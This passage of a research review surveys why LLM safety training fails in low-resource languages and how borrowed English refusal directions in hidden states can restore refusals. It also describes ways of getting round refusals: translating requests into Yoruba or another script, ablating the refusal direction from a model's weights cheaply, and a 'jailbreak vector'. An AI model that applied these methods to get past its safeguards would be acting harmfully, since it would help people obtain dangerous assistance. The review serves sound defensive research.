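# Fixing gaps in AI safety training by borrowing internal states from inputs where it works

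## Why safety training covers some inputs and not others, and how hidden states can be changed

Companies that release large language models usually train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but this safety training covers some inputs much better than others. If a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for help with a crime in English, it will almost certainly refuse. If the user translates the same request into Yoruba, a West African language, with Google Translate, the model will probably answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, sent the model 572 harmful prompts in each language, and it complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Similar gaps can appear when requests are made through pictures, speech or encoded text.

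The obvious repair is to train the model on more languages and more kinds of input. However, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, notes that most alignment methods rely on large annotated datasets, which most languages lack. A less demanding group of repairs leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. For example, while the model processes a Yoruba request, extra code changes its internal state using measurements that researchers took earlier on English requests. Below, *source inputs* are those on which safety training works, usually English text, and *target inputs* are those on which it fails.

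### Hidden states and the reach of safety training

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the list there and the lists at all earlier positions, and adds it:

new hᵢ = old hᵢ + f(old h₁, …, old hᵢ)

Here i is the position and f is the layer's own function. The list h is the *hidden state*, or activation, at that layer and position. It holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers in the smallest Llama-2 model, and 8,192 numbers and 80 layers in the largest. Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with one vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the best matches become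 the most likely next tokens. At the end of a prompt, the next token might be "Sorry" or "Sure", so the hidden state there already does much to determine whether the model refuses.

Models learn languages in pre-training, from an enormous amount of text. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) reports that English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's two trillion training tokens and Chinese only 0.13%, which is still 2.6 billion tokens. Safety training comes afterwards and uses far fewer examples, most of them in English. It adjusts the weights until the hidden states those examples produce lead to refusals, but it does not ensure that the Yoruba version of a request produces a similar hidden state. Several studies have found that safety tuning in English alone also makes models safer in other languages. Coverage therefore extends beyond English but weakens as languages get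 rarer.

Images raise a related problem. Developers often build a vision-language model by attaching an image module to a text model that has already had safety training. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding an image moves the hidden state toward the region that harmless text occupies.

A model may answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it does not represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still fails to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) distinguishes these two failures. The answer alone does not show which one occurred, but a signal borrowed from English is much more likely to work in the second case.

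### How far languages share hidden states

Borrowing from English makes sense only if requests with the same meaning in different languages produce similar hidden states somewhere in the model. There is fairly good evidence that they do, at least for common languages and simple concepts.

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2 with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's last decoding step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which word the state is closest to. In one example, they gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations and then asked it to translate "fleur". The middle layers decoded to the English word "flower", and the last layers decoded to the Chinese character for flower. Over many such prompts, the 80-layer model's hidden states decoded to no recognizable word in layers 1 to 40, mostly to English in layers 41 to 70, and to Chinese from layer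 71 on.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages because English dominated the training data. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and back, because much of a middle-layer hidden state points in directions that have no bearing on the next word, and the logit lens cannot show what those directions encode. They tested only one family of models in depth, on toy tasks.

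The logit lens only reads hidden states, but Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) changed them in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They used *activation patching*, which means running a model on two prompts and copying hidden states from one run into the other. The first prompt was to translate a German word, such as the one for "book", into Italian. The second was to translate a French word, such as the one for "lemon", into Chinese. When they copied the hidden state at the last token of the Italian prompt into the Chinese one at layers 12 to 16 of Llama-2-7B, the model answered with the Italian word for "lemon", so only the language had changed. When they copied the hidden states at the word to be translated, the concept changed instead, and the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

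The researchers then averaged the hidden states for one concept over prompts in five input languages and inserted the average. If each language had its own version of "book", the average should have been a muddle. Instead, the model gave the correct translation a higher probability than before, and other models, including Mistral 7B and Aya 23, showed the same improvement. But the concepts were all very simple, such as "lemon", and the researchers warn that complex ones might behave differently. "This request would help someone commit a crime" is a much more complex concept than those tested.

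*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended this account to whole sentences and other kinds of input. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. The hidden states of images and their captions were also more similar than chance would predict, as were those of sounds and their labels. English has no special status in this account. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese data, English sentences passed through states closer to Chinese words.

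In their experiment most relevant to safety, they subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from the hidden state for "Good", both in English, and added the difference to Llama-3's hidden states while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as a difference computed from Spanish or Chinese words did. A direction measured in one language can therefore steer a model in another, although sentiment is easier to steer than refusal, and Spanish and Chinese are not rare languages.

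More recent work supports a shared space with limits. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) cites findings that models also share grammatical concepts and some internal mechanisms across languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identified a sparse set of pathways through the layers that carries safety behavior from well-resourced languages to others. However, *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found that how much English and Mandarin share depends heavily on a model's training. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) summarizes the wider literature as showing that models keep language-specific information alongside the shared structure, and that the similarity is weaker for languages with little training data. This is a problem for the approach because the languages that most need a borrowed signal are the least likely to share the space it comes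 from.

### Measuring and changing a direction

Most of the repairs build on one result about refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless English instructions. At each layer, and at each of the template tokens that follow the instruction, they averaged the hidden states for the two groups and subtracted:

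r = average h (harmful) − average h (harmless)

This is a *difference of means*. It gives many candidate vectors per model, and they kept the one that worked best on another set of prompts. Dividing that vector by its length gives the *refusal direction* u, which has length 1. Three operations recur throughout the literature.

Projection measures how far a hidden state lies along the direction:

s = h · u

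The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Aziz and colleagues call s the *harmfulness score* because it is higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

Addition pushes the state along the direction:

h′ = h + λu

The number λ sets the strength. Because u has length 1, the score rises by exactly λ, and the part of the hidden state at right angles to u stays the same. Researchers call a fixed vector added this way a *steering vector*. Arditi and colleagues added r itself, only at the layer it came from but at every token position.

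*Ablation* removes the component along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The score is now zero. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and position so that no later layer could add the direction back.

Without any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but after ablation they mostly complied. After addition, they refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Anyone who has a model's weights can also use ablation as an attack by building it into them permanently, which cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

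The authors describe their paper as more of an existence proof than a careful study of the best way to find the direction. They also say it is unclear whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something else. Later studies found more than one direction, and *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of multilingual safety, describes two of these studies. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a separate one for refusal just after it, so a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off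 between refusal and *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. A single direction is therefore a workable simplification for steering, even if it is a poor description of everything that happens inside the model.

### What the proposals borrow

The proposals differ mainly in how much they take from the source inputs.

Some methods borrow only a direction. Wang and colleagues computed u from English prompts and added it to the model's hidden states when it processed prompts in other languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) applies the idea to Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. This approach needs no data in the target language, but it adds the same vector for every prompt, harmful or not.

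Other methods also borrow a decision threshold. Aziz and colleagues trained a *gate*, a small classifier on hidden states, mostly on prompts in well-resourced languages. When a prompt in Swahili or Khmer scores above the gate's threshold, the method adds the harmfulness direction; when it scores below, the method ablates that direction. A few examples in the target language can correct the threshold.

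A third approach takes one coordinate from the hidden state of a matching input. Zou and colleagues have the vision-language model write a caption for an image, and run the model on the caption as well as on the image. The difference between the two hidden states is the *modality shift*:

m = h (image) − h (caption)

Their method, ShiftDC, removes only the part of this shift that lies along the safety direction:

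h′ = h (image) − (m · u)u

After this change, h′ · u equals h(caption) · u, so the image input has the caption's harmfulness score and keeps the rest of its own hidden state, including the visual detail that the caption leaves out.

The most ambitious option is to borrow a map of the whole state. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, took 500 pairs of translated sentences per language. For each layer they computed an *alignment matrix* W, choosing it so that Wh for a sentence in, say, Portuguese comes as close as possible to the hidden state of its English translation. At the last token of a new prompt, their method (INCLINE) blends the predicted English state into the real one:

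h′ = h + αWh

INCLINE's strength α lies between −1 and 1 and is tuned for each language and task. The method was designed to improve accuracy on tasks such as reasoning and translation, not safety. In principle, it can carry over anything the model does better in English, including refusals, but it disturbs far more of the hidden state than a change along one direction does.

### A worked example, and when borrowing can work

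Suppose harmful English prompts have an average harmfulness score of 4, harmless ones average 0, and the model refuses once the score reaches a threshold of 3. In the target language, harmful prompts average 2 and harmless ones −1. The typical harmful prompt is still three points above the typical harmless one, but it falls one point short of the threshold. Adding 1.5u to the hidden state raises the averages to 3.5 and 0.5, so the model refuses the typical harmful prompt and still answers the typical harmless one. Lowering the threshold for this language from 3 to 1.5 would make the model refuse the same prompts, so adding a borrowed direction and lowering the threshold can address the same fault.

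Now suppose the target averages are 2 and 1.8. Scores for real prompts scatter around their averages, and here the scatter matters a great deal. For the table, we assume scores in every group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. *Selectivity* is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones.

| Inputs | Average scores (harmful, harmless) | Amount added | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity (points) |
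|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4, 0 | 0 | 84% | under 1% | 84 |
| Target, well separated | 2, −1 | 0 | 16% | under 1% | 16 |
| Target, well separated | 2, −1 | 1.5 | 69% | under 1% | 69 |
| Target, overlapping | 2, 1.8 | 0 | 16% | 12% | 4 |
| Target, overlapping | 2, 1.8 | 1.5 | 69% | 62% | 7 |
| Target, overlapping | 2, 1.8 | 3 | 98% | 96% | 1 |

Before any intervention, the model refuses 16% of harmful prompts in both target languages. The same addition then repairs refusal in one language but mostly produces over-refusal in the other. Changing the strength of the addition does not help, since the best possible selectivity in the overlapping case is about 8 points. A study that reports only the refusal rate on harmful prompts therefore cannot show that a repair works.

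A borrowed direction can work only if three conditions hold. The first is that the target hidden states represent harm. If harmful and harmless prompts produce the same hidden states, no computation on those states can tell the prompts apart, even with an alignment matrix. ShiftDC partly avoids this requirement because it takes the score from a caption. This is useful for images, where a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe inputs only about 65% of the time, but the repair then depends on whether the caption mentions the harmful content.

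Second, the source direction must separate harmful from harmless target inputs. A model could represent harm clearly in Yoruba but along a direction at right angles to the English one, so harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts would still have overlapping scores along the English direction. The evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters outside English, which resembles the overlapping case. Aziz and colleagues, who used the same three models, found that scores along a direction from well-resourced languages still separate the two groups in rarer languages but sit lower, which resembles the well-separated case. Both findings can be true, because clusters that are less distinct overall can still separate along one direction. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports less favorable, though correlational,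 evidence that harmful prompts in such languages connect only weakly to the English safety directions.

Third, the later layers must act on the change. In the example, the refusal point of 3 came from English prompts. Later layers receive the whole hidden state, not just the score, so a Yoruba prompt at 3.5 may still get an answer. Researchers can check the other two requirements by measuring hidden states, but to check this one they must intervene and read what the model writes. Aziz and colleagues did this in six low-resource languages, then sorted the harmful prompts their method failed to stop by whether the gate had flagged them. In Gemma-2-9B, the gate had wrongly classed 93.7% of these prompts as harmless, which a better threshold might fix. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gate had correctly flagged 67.8% of them, but the model still answered after the method added the direction.

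## The English refusal direction applied to other languages

The simplest of these repairs adds the English refusal direction to the hidden states of every prompt in another language. Wang and colleagues tested this in 14 languages and concluded that the refusal direction is universal, at least among languages where a model already refuses most harmful requests. Later work on rarer languages found that where safety training has failed almost completely, the English direction still stops harmful answers, but only about half of them.

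### The PolyRefuse experiment

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called PolyRefuse from the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used. The harmful prompts come from three public test sets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts into 13 more languages: German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. They then translated harmful prompts back into English and used a sentence-comparison model to score how close in meaning they were to the originals. Ten languages scored between 82 and 91 out of 100, but Yoruba scored only 72. Some Yoruba requests may therefore have lost part of their harmful meaning, which would make refusals rarer for reasons unrelated to safety training.

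For each language, they computed candidate vectors by the difference of means, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. To choose among them, they used a *refusal score*:

refusal score = log P(refusal openings) − log P(other openings)

P(refusal openings) is the total probability that the model's reply starts with a token that typically begins a refusal in that language, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. A score above zero means a refusal is more likely than not. They kept the vector whose ablation lowered the score most, after excluding any that changed the model's first-token probabilities too much. They also dropped harmful prompts that scored below zero, so the averages came only from prompts the model was inclined to refuse.

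The selection worked well in English. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating the chosen vector cut refusals of harmful prompts from 99% to 2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5% to 68.0%.

To measure compliance, the researchers translated the models' answers back into English and used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to label each one as a refusal or not. Before any intervention, Gemma-2-9B complied with fewer than 8% of the 572 harmful test prompts in every language except Yoruba, where it complied with 56.6%. Llama complied with fewer than 4% in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Russian, but with 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest compliance rate of the models in English, at 9.6%, and complied with 74.0% of the prompts in Yoruba.

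### Removing the direction and adding it

Ablating the English direction tests whether it causes refusals in other languages. Compliance rose sharply in every language where the models had been refusing. If each language had its own refusal mechanism, refusals in German or Thai would have remained. Ablating vectors from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in the other languages. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma refuses less often, ablating the English vector raised its compliance from 57% to 87%, so those refusals also depend on this direction.

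The reverse operation, adding the refusal vector, matters more for safety. When Wang and colleagues added vectors from English, German or Thai, compliance with harmful prompts fell to near zero in most languages on all three models. With the English vector, Gemma's compliance fell to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%. Yoruba also had the highest remaining compliance with the German and Thai vectors, although the rate varied by model.

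The researchers' explanation is that a vector has little effect on refusal in a language for which the model has no representation of safety. This seems too strong for Gemma, which refused over 40% of harmful Yoruba prompts without the vector and over 70% with it.

A more serious problem is that these tests covered only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything in German would also reach 0% compliance. The experiment shows that an English vector can control refusal in other languages, but not that the model stays useful in them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate any concrete defense.

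### Parallel directions and blurred groups

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues compared the directions themselves. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers used it to compare each language's chosen refusal direction with every other language's difference of means at all layers and template tokens. Similarity was high across languages and peaked near the layer the direction came from: around layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. If the directions are approximately parallel, as the researchers describe them, adding the English vector to a Thai prompt's hidden state moves it roughly along the line that separates harmful from harmless Thai prompts.

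However, parallel directions are of little use if harmful and harmless prompts overlap. To measure how well the two groups separate, the researchers used the *silhouette score*. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to other prompts in its own group (harmful or harmless) and b its average distance to prompts in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The table lists the average scores alongside the compliance rates before any intervention.

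| Language | Llama: complied | Llama: silhouette | Qwen: complied | Qwen: silhouette | Gemma: complied | Gemma: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

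English has the clearest separation between harmful and harmless prompts on every model. Wang and colleagues argue that weaker separation in other languages is a key reason why models comply with harmful requests, but the Yoruba results suggest it is probably not the full explanation. On Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has a better silhouette score than German, yet the models comply with far more harmful Yoruba requests. The researchers suggest that harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless one. The score also uses distances in the whole hidden state, most of which has no bearing on refusal. Separation along the refusal direction would be more informative, but researchers still dispute how much of it remains in rare languages.

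Another experiment gives more direct evidence about the harmful prompts that get answered. On two-dimensional plots of the hidden states, these prompts lay between the refused harmful prompts and the harmless ones. The researchers computed a "jailbreak vector" by subtracting the average hidden state of the refused harmful prompts from that of the answered ones. They tested it in German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese. Subtracting the vector from the hidden states of answered prompts cut compliance from 100% to 25% or less in all cases. Adding it to the hidden states of refused prompts raised compliance from zero to between 20% and 100%.

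In these six languages, many of the failures seem to be borderline cases that a small intervention can correct, which fits the near-complete success of adding the English vector. This test did not include Yoruba.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so its weak response might not have been typical of low-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia with about a million native speakers. Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic script. On a common scale of language resources from 0 (fewest) to 5 (most), Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba in class 2. Belarusian is in class 3, the same as Thai.

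Without intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova then added the English vector. The table includes the Yoruba result from Wang and colleagues for comparison, and its last column shows the fall in compliance divided by the starting rate.

| Model | Language | Complied before | Complied after adding the English vector | Share of compliance removed |
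|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yoruba | 58% | 28% | 52% |

The vector nearly eliminates compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian and roughly halves it in the other three languages, though the largest drops in percentage points are in Bashkir (47) and Tajik (49). A model that still answers four in ten harmful requests is not safe. These figures again cover only harmful prompts.

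Ivanova's more original experiment varied the source language of the refusal vector. Wang and colleagues had mostly taken vectors from languages in which the models refuse reliably. Ivanova extracted one vector each from English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and ablated each vector on prompts in all four languages.

The raw results are easy to misread because of a ceiling effect. Ablation raises compliance, but the model already complies with 92.0% of harmful Tajik prompts, so even a perfect vector can add only 8 points. When Ivanova ablated the Tajik vector on Tajik prompts, compliance was 92.0%. This looks like a successful attack until one compares it with the identical starting rate. To correct for this, Ivanova computed a normalized effect size:

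Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Δ is the fraction by which ablation reduces the refusal rate. A value of 1 means that every refusal disappeared, 0 means that the rate didn't change, and a negative value means that the model refused more often than before. Each cell below gives compliance after ablation, with Δ in brackets.

| Source of the vector | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
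|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The English vector works on every target language, including the two in which the model hardly ever refuses. The Bashkir and Tajik vectors fail even on their own languages. Ivanova concludes that vectors from badly aligned languages do not reliably change refusal on any target. However, the Tajik vector did raise Belarusian compliance from 24.7% to 71.9%, so it evidently contains some of the shared refusal direction.

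The effect size also becomes unstable near the ceiling. In Tajik, compliance can rise on only about 46 of the 572 prompts, so a few changed answers move Δ noticeably. For the Belarusian vector on Bashkir prompts, Ivanova's 95% confidence interval for compliance runs from 86.9% to 92.1%, which includes the starting rate of 87.9%, so the effect of 0.13 might be zero. The effect of −1.30 corresponds to a fall from 87.9% to 72.2%, which is too large to be sampling noise but smaller than the normalized figure makes it look.

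### Why a language can be a bad source but a usable target

The extraction method probably explains much of this asymmetry. A difference of means captures refusal only if the model tends to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones. In Bashkir, the model answers most prompts of both kinds, so the difference mainly reflects what the prompts are about. Picking the candidate vector that most reduces refusal does not help much either, because there is little refusal to reduce.

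Ablating the English refusal direction works in another language only if the model's refusals in that language depend on it, and adding the direction works only if the later layers respond to it. Neither requires the model to already refuse many requests in that language.

The Yoruba results fit this account. Wang and colleagues found that Yoruba vectors transferred poorly to other languages on Llama and Qwen, but somewhat better on Gemma, the model that refuses Yoruba requests most often. This asymmetry is not much of a problem when repairing a model, because English is available as a source.

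Ivanova's geometric results show that the angle between two languages' refusal directions can be a misleading guide to whether a vector will transfer between them. At layer 30, where the English vector came from, only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The Bashkir direction was at nearly a right angle to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Bashkir's similarity to English peaked later, around layers 35 to 40, while Tajik's peaked around layers 20 to 25. The silhouette scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. Despite Bashkir's low score and near-zero cosine similarity, ablating the English vector in Bashkir removed about four fifths of the remaining refusals, and adding it halved compliance.

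A right angle between two differences of means therefore doesn't show that a borrowed vector will fail, because the Bashkir difference may be a poor estimate of the direction that controls refusal in Bashkir.

### Harm and refusal directions in more languages

This caution applies to two studies that measured hidden states in rare languages without altering those states. *Minionese* covers 18 languages in four tiers, from English and Spanish at the top to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese at the bottom. It pairs each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version of similar wording and length. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence becomes a request for a letter encouraging peace. This pairing makes measured differences less likely to reflect topic or style instead of harm.

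For each language, the researchers trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts from hidden states, and took the directions the classifiers used as a *harmfulness subspace*. They measured the smallest angle between that subspace and the English one. On Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, the angle was 40 to 65 degrees for top-tier languages and 85 to 90 degrees for bottom-tier ones. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the top-tier subspaces share a good deal with the English one, while the bottom-tier subspaces share almost nothing with it.

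Even the top-tier angles look large compared with those of Wang and colleagues, whose directions were nearly parallel. The difference in method may explain part of the gap. With thousands of dimensions and only 770 prompts per language, many classifiers can separate the same two groups, so classifier directions can diverge even when the difference-of-means directions agree.

The study also searched for up to five directions that together control refusal. Along each direction, it measured the *margin*, which is the average score of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones. Only the main direction carried over:

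| Model | Margin along the main direction, English | Margin along the main direction, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

Along the other four directions, the margins outside English were near zero or negative, so adding those directions to a prompt in another language might make the model less safe. This supports borrowing a single vector instead of a richer description of English refusal.

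For the bottom tier of languages, though, even the main direction had margins near zero. The search explicitly rewarded large margins in other languages, so this failure is more informative and the success in common languages somewhat less so.

Results were almost as bad for Swahili, although it is in the third tier. Qwen answered 96% of the harmful Swahili prompts and Aya answered 95%. So the amount of training data imperfectly predicts which languages need a repair.

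*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reached a similarly gloomy result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It measured how much of the English refusal vector reappears in another language's difference of means:

retained share = (r English · r other) / (r English · r English)

In almost every combination of language and model, this share was below 10%, and in several it was negative. The exception was Swahili on Llama, with a share of 27% and a cosine similarity of 0.46. *Minionese*, however, found almost no Swahili margin on Llama. The two studies used different prompts and different ways of finding the direction, and either could explain the disagreement. The models' tokenizers also break Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the hidden states before any safety processing occurs.

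Whether a model refuses a harmful prompt can depend on the script as well as the language. *Minionese* includes prompts that keep the words of a language but change the alphabet. Aya complied with 14% of harmful prompts in ordinary Korean and 98% of the same prompts in Latin letters. Translating the Korean prompts into English and back, which produces slightly unnatural phrasing, raised compliance to 51%. Wang et al. and Ivanova used only ordinary translations, so a language that counts as safe in their tables may be unsafe in another script.

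### Smaller units than a direction

The English refusal direction as a whole might carry over to other languages even if the finer parts of the model's refusal mechanism do not. Researchers can study those parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a *feature* and ideally represents one recognizable concept.

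In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) applied this method to the three models Wang and colleagues used for their main comparisons. Separately for English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi, they picked the five features at each layer that best predicted harmful answers and the five that best predicted harmless ones.

The features varied widely between languages, and English overlapped least with the other seven. In the late layers, its safety features overlapped with those of any other language by at most 3% on Llama, 4% on Gemma and 13% on Qwen. Indonesian and Vietnamese shared 60% of their harmless features on Qwen. Overlap on Llama and Gemma was greatest in the middle layers, while the features predicted safety best in the late ones. These results raise doubts about borrowing from English, and the researchers suggest that such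 transfer may lack a geometric basis.

The behavioral results of Wang and colleagues are a reason not to read too much into this. The five features are a small part of a hidden state, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose them by whether the answer was harmful, not whether the request was. There is also reason to expect a difference of means to transfer better to other languages, because both averages come from prompts in the same language and the subtraction largely cancels whatever marks a hidden state as English.

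Swapping individual features between languages can change the language a model writes in. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones in Qwen, the share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. The same swap barely changed the output language in Llama, where the Vietnamese and Chinese features had much less in common.

Evidence from individual neurons is more encouraging. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied neurons, meaning single numbers in the output of one part of each layer. For English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, they listed the 5,000 neurons that responded most strongly to unsafe prompts compared with safe ones. On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the neurons in each list appeared in all six, whereas random lists of the same size would share almost none.

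Setting the shared neurons to zero raised the average rate of successful attacks from 16% to 69% on Qwen and from 27% to 72% on Llama. Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed the rate by less than 3 percentage points. Xie and colleagues then recorded the average values of the shared neurons while a model wrote refusals in English and Chinese, and added these values to the same neurons while the model processed prompts in other languages. This lowered the average rate of unsafe answers on all three models they tried. The method also borrows from well-covered languages, and it worked even though most of the neurons on each list were not common to all six languages.

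### How universal the direction is

Ivanova's results show that a refusal vector from one language does not always work on another. Among languages in which a model refuses most harmful requests, vectors do transfer broadly, including those from English, German, Chinese, Thai, Japanese, Korean and Russian. The Belarusian vector is nearly as good, even though the model refuses harmful requests less reliably in Belarusian. But Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which may help, so it is a lenient test of what happens in rare languages. Having a larger relative isn't enough by itself, since Tajik and Persian are largely mutually intelligible and the model still answered nearly every harmful Tajik request.

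The studies cover a narrower range of models than of languages. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova added vectors to four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2024 and of the same general design. *Aya* and the Qwen3 models appear only in the studies of geometry and neurons. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from a different design. It reports that refusal vectors transfer between English and Chinese in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which fills in masked words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. But English and Chinese dominate that model's training data, so this too is an easy case.

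In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. It reasons in writing before it answers and sends each token through a few of its 128 specialized subnetworks. In the middle layers, the harm directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the English one. The English vector was much longer, at 37 compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages. These languages thus seem to share the English direction but produce a weaker signal along it.

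Adding the harm direction in a single pass through the model did not produce refusals, because the effect faded within about two layers. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step of writing the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and 4% of harmless prompts. A random vector of the same size led it to refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts. The model does most of its reasoning in Latin letters even when the prompt is in an Indian language, which may make it unusually responsive to a direction shared with English.

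## Deciding when and how strongly to add the English signal

Adding the English refusal vector to every prompt makes a model more likely to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a practical repair needs a rule for when to add the vector and how much to add. Aziz and colleagues use a gate for this, which raised average selectivity from 34.0 to 54.5 percentage points in six low-resource languages. A simpler rule sets a minimum harmfulness score for every prompt. It produced large gains in some African languages but also made one model refuse every harmless request. Several of the reported results also contradict each other.

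### Harmful prompts with scores that are too low

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1% each, such as English, Chinese and Polish, are high-resource. Seven with 0.1% to 1%, such as Arabic and Hindi, are medium-resource. The other six, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, are low-resource.

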